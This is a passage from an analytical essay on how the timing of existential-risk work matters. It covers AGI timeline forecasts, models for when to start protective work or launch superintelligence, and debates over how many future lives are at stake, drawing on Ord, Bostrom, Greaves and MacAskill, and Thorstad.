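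Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to distrust the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. But this evidence covers only short-run progress, and a forecaster who underestimated those 18 months could still be right that the last steps will take decades.

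### Planning by the date with a 10% chance

Some people who want a halt to AI development would set the deadline at the date when the probability of AGI reaches 10%, instead of the median date. They argue that AGI could automate further AI research and so lead quickly to systems that nobody can control, and that planning by the median accepts an even chance of being too late when the whole world is at stake. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they say that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it does about AI. On the forecasts they cited in early 2026, the 10% date was the end of that year.

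Critics objected to the probability. One put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000. If so, the 10% date is far off. Another pointed out that the Metaculus questions behind such forecasts depend on lists of tests, such as a Turing test and a set of exam questions, and that a system could pass them without being able to do AI research or threaten anyone. Supporters replied that a single system able to pass all the tests would be general enough to do much else. That may be so, but it is a separate claim, to which the forecasters did not assign a probability. A third critic doubted that the probability of catastrophe following AGI is above 10%. That doubt affects p0 and not the deadline.

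A more basic problem is that the proposal replaces a range of dates with one. In the example with deadlines of three, ten and 40 years, the 10% date is year three. Using T = 3 in the linear formula gives a loss of 26.7 million beings a year, almost four times the correct 6.9 million. The median date, year ten, gives 8 million, which is much closer. A date 11.7 years away gives exactly the right answer, but that date would change with different probabilities.

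Choosing projects by the 10% date can also exclude good work. A project that takes five years to pay off would come too late in only one of the three cases, so it keeps 90% of its value. Dropping it for a two-year project is a mistake if it would do more than about 11% more good when both finish in time. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which needs five years but keeps 80% of its expected value on his forecast. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the interview, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that maximises impact as a common mistake. People risk making that mistake if they apply the 10% rule to everything they do.

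The proposal makes more sense as advice about part of a portfolio. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he rejects plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that would fail, with no fallback, if the crucial events came later. Having something ready by the 10% date meets both of his requirements, as long as other work continues after that date.

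### When the forecast changes

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

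Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the next revision could easily move the forecast later again.

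Suppose that such a revision moves the deadline from four years away to one. With p0 fixed at 1%, the loss from delay rises from 20 million beings a year to 80 million. With a proportional chance, the loss stays at 4 million a year, but the total that the effort can save falls from 16 million to 4 million. A revision also changes the estimated loss from past delay. With p0 fixed, people who put off an effort for a year, believing that the deadline was 20 years away, would have estimated the loss at 4 million beings. If they then learn that the deadline was only five years away when they began to wait, the estimate rises to 16 million.

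People who expect to revise their forecast of the deadline should include that uncertainty in the calculation now. If a report due next week will show the deadline to be either five or 35 years away, with equal probability, the average is 20 years, which suggests a loss of 4 million beings a year. But the report will show a yearly loss of either 16 million or 2.3 million. The average of those losses, 9.1 million, is the right figure to use before the report comes out, and it is what E[1/T] gives. A forecaster who has stated the full range of uncertainty should not expect the next revision to raise or lower the figure on average.

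Decisions can change the deadline even without new evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are for a world in which things go, as it put it in August, "as fast as is technically feasible". An agreement to pause development would move the dates back. If the chance of success is proportional to working time, an extra year before the deadline is worth 4 million beings to an effort already under way, the same as starting a year sooner.

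The passage of time also gives evidence about the deadline. If three years pass in the three-deadline example and the nearest deadline turns out not to be the real one, the probabilities of the other two rise to 44% and 56%. The loss from further delay then falls from 6.9 million beings a year to 4.7 million. This update requires knowing that the real deadline has not passed. People would probably notice a fire, but they could pass a point of no return without noticing it and keep working on an effort that could no longer succeed.

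## When waiting is worth its cost

In arguments about existential risk, delay can mean starting protective work later or letting a dangerous technology arrive later. In the linear model, a late start raises t while the deadline, T, stays fixed, so the chance of success falls. A later arrival raises T and gives protective work more time. Someone can therefore want the work to start today and the technology to arrive in fifty years. The model leaves out what people gain by starting late and what they lose when a useful technology arrives late.

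### Reasons to start later, and reasons to start now

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. Only one, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because the further off a danger is, the less people know about its form and how to reduce it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

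The other four effects favour an early start:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading in the wrong direction gains more from a correction the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: people who train early, or make an organisation more efficient, have more years in which to use the improvement.
- Growth: early work can produce more work later, through invested money or new recruits. Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours.
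- Serial depth: some work has stages that have to follow one another, as builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Growth is a reason to recruit now but also to put off direct work, since more people will be available to do it later. Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more research on specific risks in the decades after. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or that earns the subject academic respect. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay, crossposted from the Global Priorities Project, added that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that a group that waits may disband before doing any.

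Ord based his advice on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The median in his March 2026 forecast was only 12 years away. By his reasoning, nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to postpone research on AI than it was in 2014.

### How long to let resources grow

Suppose that a group can begin direct work now or first let its money and staff grow at a rate g. If its chance of success is proportional both to its resources when it begins and to the time left, then

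p(t) = k × e^(gt) × (T − t)

Here k is the chance gained per year of work at the group's present size. Waiting a little longer adds a proportion g to the resources and uses up a proportion 1/(T − t) of the remaining time. The group should wait as long as the gain is larger, so the best time to start is when

T − t = 1/g

With 10% growth and a deadline 20 years away, waiting a year at first adds 10% to the resources and uses up 5% of the remaining time. These percentages become equal after ten years. By then the resources have grown to 2.72 times their original size and half the time is left, so the chance of success is 36% higher than with an immediate start. In the running example, this raises the chance from 1% to 1.36% and the expected number of beings saved from 80 million to about 109 million. If the deadline is ten years away or less, waiting never improves the chance of success, so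 the group should start now.

How long to wait depends heavily on g. With 5% growth there is no reason to wait, even with 20 years left. Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* roughly estimates that funding within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers, grew 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. If that rate continued, the group would wait until about three years before the deadline, and its chance of success would rise from 1% to 32%.

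That figure is implausible, because recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, as Ord pointed out, and a group can lose its money. The FTX Foundation, which Cook and Corlouer name as one of the main funders, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The group should subtract any such risk from g. A 5% chance each year of losing everything while waiting reduces growth from 10% to 5%, which removes the reason to wait in the running example.

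Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. The simple rule would not support that conclusion at 37% growth, but slower growth, diminishing returns or an uncertain deadline could each support it. A funder who controls only part of the money also has to consider how other funders will respond, because spending early achieves less than the calculation suggests if it leads them to spend less on the problem.

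### Diminishing returns and an uncertain deadline

The chance of success may grow more slowly than the amount of work. If it follows the logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance, the best starting date is still year ten, because the date that allows the most work also gives the highest chance. But the gain from waiting falls from 36% to 10%.

When nobody knows the deadline, diminishing returns can change the best starting date as well. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be five or 35 years away, and resources grow by 10% a year. The table gives the overall chance of success under both assumptions about returns, each set so that starting immediately with a known 20-year deadline gives a 1% chance.

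| Start | Chance proportional to work | Chance logarithmic in work |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00% | 0.86% |
| Year 10 | 1.70% | 0.70% |
| Year 25 | 3.05% | 0.80% |

If the chance is proportional to the work, the group does best to wait until year 25, although it will have done nothing if the deadline was in year five. If the chance follows the logarithmic curve, the group should start now, because even five years of work would provide more than half of the 1%.

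Cotton-Barratt used this kind of reasoning to qualify Ord's advice. He compared extra work on the case where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with extra work on the case where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Only people working now can help with the early case, while many people will have time to work on the later one. For each case, he multiplied its probability by the relevance of present work to it, then divided by the total work it would receive.

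Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work if it arrived late. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra direct work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra direct work on late arrival. A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work in future, which made work on late arrival worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between. Each median came from only five to eight people, and their estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times.

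A commenter on Ord's essay objected that starting early has no net advantage, because people who start early take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else. This objection is fair if others will have time to solve the easy problems later, but it fails if the deadline comes before they can.

### Postponing the technology when future generations count

Postponing a technology also postpones its benefits. In 2003, Bostrom calculated an extreme case of this loss by estimating how many people could be alive if humanity had already settled the surrounding galaxies. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13. He estimated that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. That allows 10^38 simulated people at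 a time. If each of them lives for a century, every second of delay loses roughly 10^29 potential lives. If only biological humans are counted, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to make speed urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources could support the same population for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Raising the probability that humanity ever gets there by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, enough to offset ten million years of delay. The number of lives lost per second cancels out, so the result is the same for 10^29 as for 10^13. The result does depend on how long the resources last. If they lasted only a thousand years, a percentage point would offset ten years of delay.

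In the running example, starting protective work a year late lowers the chance of averting the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. On the billion-year assumption, that is as bad as postponing the settlement of space by 500,000 years.

Bostrom's argument gives safety priority over speed, but it does not show that slower development is safer. Someone who accepts it still needs some evidence that delay reduces the total risk. A forum essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes that the argument justifies judging AI by different standards from housing policy or medicine.

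*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to estimate whether delaying superintelligent AI would reduce total existential risk. It separates state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable (asteroids, nuclear war), from step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. The paper assumes that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. It uses estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice* for the other risks. Nuclear war carries an existential risk of about one in 1,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only about 0.001 percentage points. Climate change adds about the same, and natural disasters add less. On these numbers, delay clearly reduces total existential risk.

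Other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, are a better reason for speed, because a superintelligence that shared human aims might protect people from them. If these technologies add more than one percentage point of risk a year, an earlier arrival of superintelligence is safer. The one-point figure is a guess, which the paper describes as very uncertain.

A 2021 model by Binder gives a condition for the best launch date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it: launch when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the background hazard. Let h be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and P(t) the probability that a launch at time t causes one. If a successful launch ends the other risks, humanity's chance of surviving is

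e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor at the rate h and raises the second as the launch becomes safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second factor grows at a rate greater than h.

Suppose that a launch today has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and that other existential risks total 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is then in about 29 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%.

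### When only people alive today count

On a person-affecting view, waiting 29 years is very costly, because many people now alive would die in the meantime. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age first. His 2026 paper does the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy when

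(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The limit is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Comparing "now" with "never" leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. To include it, Bostrom lets m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The launch risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

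t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If this is negative, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, under the formula, it is best to wait until the launch risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). This is nearly the same trade-off as Binder's, except that it uses an individual's yearly risk of dying instead of humanity's yearly risk of extinction. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months instead of 29 years.

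The table shows the best wait for several launch risks. The first figure in each cell applies if all future years of life are equally valuable, and the second applies if they are discounted by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now / now | now / now | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / now | now / 29.1 years | 14.3 / 75.8 years |
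| 10% | now / now | 8.1 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 / 8.2 months | 1.3 / 1.3 years | 1.7 / 1.7 years | 1.9 / 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety improves quickly, because the risk is soon low. They are also short when safety hardly improves and the risk is moderate, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. Discounting lengthens many of the waits, since centuries of extra life then count for much less than the next few decades. It can instead shorten them if life after superintelligence is much better than life now, because the better life then counts for less the later it starts. Making that life only twice as good is enough to remove the 2.6-year wait in the table, even with the 3% discount.

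The recommended wait also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% does give an average of 40 more years of life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are young enough to survive a short delay. Putting 0.8% into the formula raises the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the model clearly exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait.

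Bostrom also considers a pause just before launch. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the launch risk would be 20% if it existed today. The best pause after it arrives is then about nine months. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

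The result depends on an assumed burst of progress, in which the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. Nobody has measured such rates. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could shift development to less careful groups or become a permanent ban, and he does not endorse any particular policy.

### Objections to leaving out future people

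In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch, because they are more likely to die while waiting.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that a calculation in years of life leaves out much of what living people want, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis, which he had not done. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part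 of a more plausible view. Another critic was not satisfied, and said that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

The critics' point matters more if more people share their concern for future generations. One participant doubted that many do, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But even a little concern is enough to change the answer. If 10^16 future people are at stake, and each counts for only a thousandth as much as a person alive today, their lives still outweigh the 1,400 years that Bostrom hopes to give everyone now living.

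The condition also has an awkward consequence for people who do count only the living. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies. Launching a system that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then meet the condition, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, more than 40. Many people who would accept a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds would reject that plan. The two come out the same in the calculation because it adds up years of life without regard to who gets them.

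### What an extra year or two would buy

In 2026, leading AI developers called for slowing development enough to gain an extra year or two, which would move the deadline. If p0 is fixed, moving the deadline from 20 years away to 22 doesn't change the 80 million beings that an effort starting today saves in expectation. It only lowers the loss for each year of delay from 4 million to 3.6 million. If the chance of success is instead proportional to working time, two more years add 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million beings. The gain is the same for a nearer deadline, but it is a larger share of what the effort could achieve. If only two years were left, two more would double the chance of success. An extension also helps every project working towards the same deadline, whereas starting one project earlier helps only that project.

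On the total view, even the 0.05-percentage-point reduction in risk that one effort gains from an extra year easily justifies the delay, provided that the slowdown does not raise other risks by as much. But on Bostrom's person-affecting view, if the risk at launch is 50%, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if it cuts that risk by about 1.2 percentage points at his assumed death rate, or by about 0.3 at the actual one. The 2022 guess of one percentage point a year falls between the two, so for people who count only the living, the case for an extra year depends on which death rate they use.

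## How many beings are at stake

Estimates of the number of beings at stake, N, range from 8 billion to 10^52 or more. In the running example, the expected loss from a day's delay is about 11,000 beings if N is 8 billion and about 10^46 if N is 10^52. Forecasts of the deadline, by comparison, mostly differ by a factor of a hundred or less.

### Where the figures come from

Estimates of the number of future people multiply a population by a length of time. Bostrom's 2013 figure of 10^16 assumes that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, roughly as long as the planet will stay habitable. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. His figure of 10^52 assumes that humanity settles space and that minds can run on computers. He pointed out that even with the smaller figure, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least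 a hundred million lives, because 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use six scenarios.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
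| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The scenarios differ so much in size that the expected number of lives depends almost entirely on the largest one with any real probability. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected number, whatever the other scenarios add. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. For readers who distrust speculative scenarios, they also use 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and 10^14, which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

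The figure of 10^14 can reflect different beliefs about how long humanity will last. In the table, it corresponds to humanity lasting a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives $100 saves in expectation. They compare this with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000.

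| Spending | N = 10^14 | N = 10^18 | N = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

NASA's asteroid survey began in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of an asteroid at least 10 km wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that early warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. If N, the expected number of future beings, is 10^18, the survey saved lives at 20 cents each, though Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports their estimate as 14 cents. If N is 10^14, the survey cost $2,000 per life saved, half the cost of saving one with bednets, but finding the remaining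 asteroids would cost more than $3 million per life. Only their estimate for spending on AI safety is far below the cost of bednets at every N. It also has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard data exist on what such spending achieves.

Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* uses an even lower N, 10^13, and estimates the cost of the asteroid survey at about $7 a life. It assumes a 1-in-6,000 chance per century that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth, and a one-in-a-million chance that the impact ends humanity. At a cost of $70 million, though, those inputs give about $42,000 a life. The $7 figure is correct only if the impact is certain. With this N, the lowest, bednets would have been about ten times better value than the survey.

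### From one life an hour to 10^36 a minute

Some supporters of work on existential risk convert N into the number of lives that an hour of work saves. A pessimistic version of the calculation starts with 10^16 lives on Earth. It allows a 99% chance that present efforts cannot affect the long-run future, because it would be a surprising coincidence to be alive at the one time when everything is at stake. It then supposes that 100,000 people each work 1,000 hours a year for 10,000 years, or 10^12 hours in all, and that this raises the chance of lasting safety by one percentage point. The expected number of lives saved per hour is

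10^16 × 0.01 × 0.01 / 10^12 = 1

If an hour of work costs $100, that is also one life per $100. A moderate version changes five of the assumptions.

| Change | Effect on lives saved per hour |
|---|---|
| N is 10^52 instead of 10^16 | × 10^36 |
| Digital minds and interstellar travel each have a one-in-three chance of being possible | ÷ 10, roughly |
| The chance of having no long-run influence is 90% instead of 99% | × 10 |
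| The work takes 1,000 years instead of 10,000 | × 10 |
| It adds ten percentage points to the chance of safety instead of one | × 10 |

The result is 10^38 lives an hour, or about 10^36 a minute. Two of the 38 zeros come from greater optimism about the work. The changes in the second and third rows cancel out, and the other 36 zeros come from N. An optimistic version keeps the same assumptions about the work but adds 36 more zeros by giving future computers a small chance of coming close to the limits of physics. These figures therefore give almost no information about how useful a minute of work is. If the work were a million times less effective than the moderate version assumes, it would still save 10^30 lives a minute.

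### Whether people who never exist can be saved

Saving someone usually means keeping alive a person who would otherwise die. If humanity died out tomorrow, about 8 billion people would die. When N is 10^16, they make up less than one in a million of the beings the calculation counts as lost, and the rest would never be born.

Supporters sometimes reply that people far away in time are as real as people far away in space. That is plausible for people who will exist whatever anyone does now. But the calculation counts people who will exist only if the effort succeeds. If it fails, they never exist, so it has not failed to save any of them. Someone who holds the total view can avoid the word "saved" and say that the effort makes a great many good lives more likely. On a person-affecting view, doing so benefits nobody.

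Extinction would still be a disaster for people now alive. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the value of preventing it to them alone. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by a hundredth. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. That is good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries, but worse value than the best global health programmes.

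Lewis's mean cost per year of life saved probably makes the work look too expensive. He averaged the cost per year over uncertain inputs, and that cost becomes very large in the cases where the money achieves little. Someone who ranks options by expected value should instead divide the money by the expected number of years saved. Lewis expected $1 billion to save about 330,000 years of life, which is $3,000 per year, less than his mean.

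Even so, people who count only the living may prefer to work on smaller catastrophes. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of saving a life by preventing nuclear war at $1,250. Lewis's $3,000 per year of life comes to nearly $100,000 per person, at an average of 32.5 years each. Preventing nuclear war looks so much cheaper mainly because the post gives it a 40% chance this century, while Lewis gives extinction 1%. The $1,250 is too low, because the post combines the chance of any nuclear war with the average death toll of a full-scale one, 5 billion. But the general point is sound, because on a person-affecting view a war that kills 5 billion people is more than half as bad as extinction, so preventing it matters more if it is much more likely.

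On some versions of the person-affecting view, future miserable lives count against survival while future happy lives count for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill noted in an earlier version of their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that extinction might then even count as good. They also discussed people who give less weight to later lives simply because they are later. With a discount of 1% a year, an endless future at today's population is worth no more than one undiscounted century. N would then be about 8 billion again, even on the total view. Few moral philosophers defend such a discount.

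### Small cuts in a risk that lasts a billion years

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and disputes the size of N. He begins with Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point. Humanity can reach 10^16 lives only by surviving for ten million centuries, and a catastrophe could come in any of them. If the risk is r in each century, the cumulative risk over n centuries is

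1 − (1 − r)^n

Cutting this cumulative risk by 10^-8 requires humanity to have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries. The risk per century, r, must then be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century. The cut that Bostrom describes as tiny therefore means making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than they think this one is. At a constant 20% per century, the chance of lasting the billion years is about one in 10^969,000.

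Thorstad adds that people alive today have some influence over the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but little over the risk a million centuries from now. The running example partly avoids his objection, because its 1% is the chance of averting one particular catastrophe. But N must then be the number of beings who will live if humanity survives that catastrophe and still faces all the later ones. That number may be far smaller than 10^16.

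### A model that includes the other catastrophes

Thorstad uses a simple model, originally Ord's, to show how much the later risks matter. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, which is also worth W. So

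W = (1 − r)(v + W)

and therefore

W = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, and leave later centuries as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + W, which equals v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

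The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on r, because two effects cancel out. When r is high, removing a tenth of it is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but humanity can expect to survive for a shorter time afterwards. Halving a 20% risk therefore has the same value as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk gains only one extra century.

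If each century contains 8 billion lives and the risk of catastrophe is a constant 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 40 billion lives. With this value of N in the running example, an effort that begins today saves 400 million beings in expectation, and a year's delay loses 20 million, compared with 10^14 and 5 × 10^12 when N was 10^16. A lower risk makes N larger, but the risk must be at least 1% for the effort to reduce it by one percentage point, so N cannot exceed 800 billion on this model.

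Thorstad applied the same correction to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk from engineered diseases. They assumed 10^16 years of future life. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life, well below the roughly $100 that Thorstad takes as a standard for global health. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, and the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000.

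The limit of one extra century depends on later centuries being no more valuable than this one. *High risk, low reward* also considers futures that improve. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain is f × v/r. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is f × v × (2 − r)/r². The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk as a multiple of the present century's value.

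| How the value of a century changes | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in a straight line | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |

Rapid growth can therefore restore a very large N, but only if existential risk is low. This is a problem for people who argue that existential risk deserves priority because the risk is high. They can still appeal to space settlement, which might allow 10^25 lives in one century, but humanity would first have to survive long enough to settle the galaxy.

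### How many people there are likely to be

Large estimates of N usually assume that the population stays near the most that Earth, or space, can support. Thorstad objects that demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. The average number of births per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and is already below replacement in most rich countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if births settle at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe happened. At 1.8 births per woman, the total would be about 30 billion.

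The decline may not last, because groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. But his objection lowers N to 30 billion only for someone nearly certain that the decline is permanent. Even a 1% chance that the population recovers to ten billion and lasts a million years adds 10^12 expected lives, more than 30 times the 30 billion.

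He also tests a much more optimistic scenario from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humans spread from Earth in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's assumptions, $1 million spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same amount spent on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad shows that this threshold depends on how soon settlers move on from each planet. If they spend a thousand years filling one before they travel five light-years to the next, their average speed falls to half a percent of the speed of light, and the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

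### If the danger is temporary

The most important objection to the simple model is that the risk may not stay constant. Many people who think existential risk is high now also expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that the ones that survive this period become much safer.

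Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works out what this would mean. Suppose that the risk is r for the next m centuries, including this one, and s in every century afterwards. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^m] + f × r × (1 − r)^(m−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The rest is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table applies the formula to a 10% cut in a 20% risk, with gains again in present centuries.

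| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 3 centuries | 1.3 | 13 | 12,800 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2,700 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The gain is enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Even if the risk fell from 20% to 1%, the 10% cut would be worth at most two centuries.

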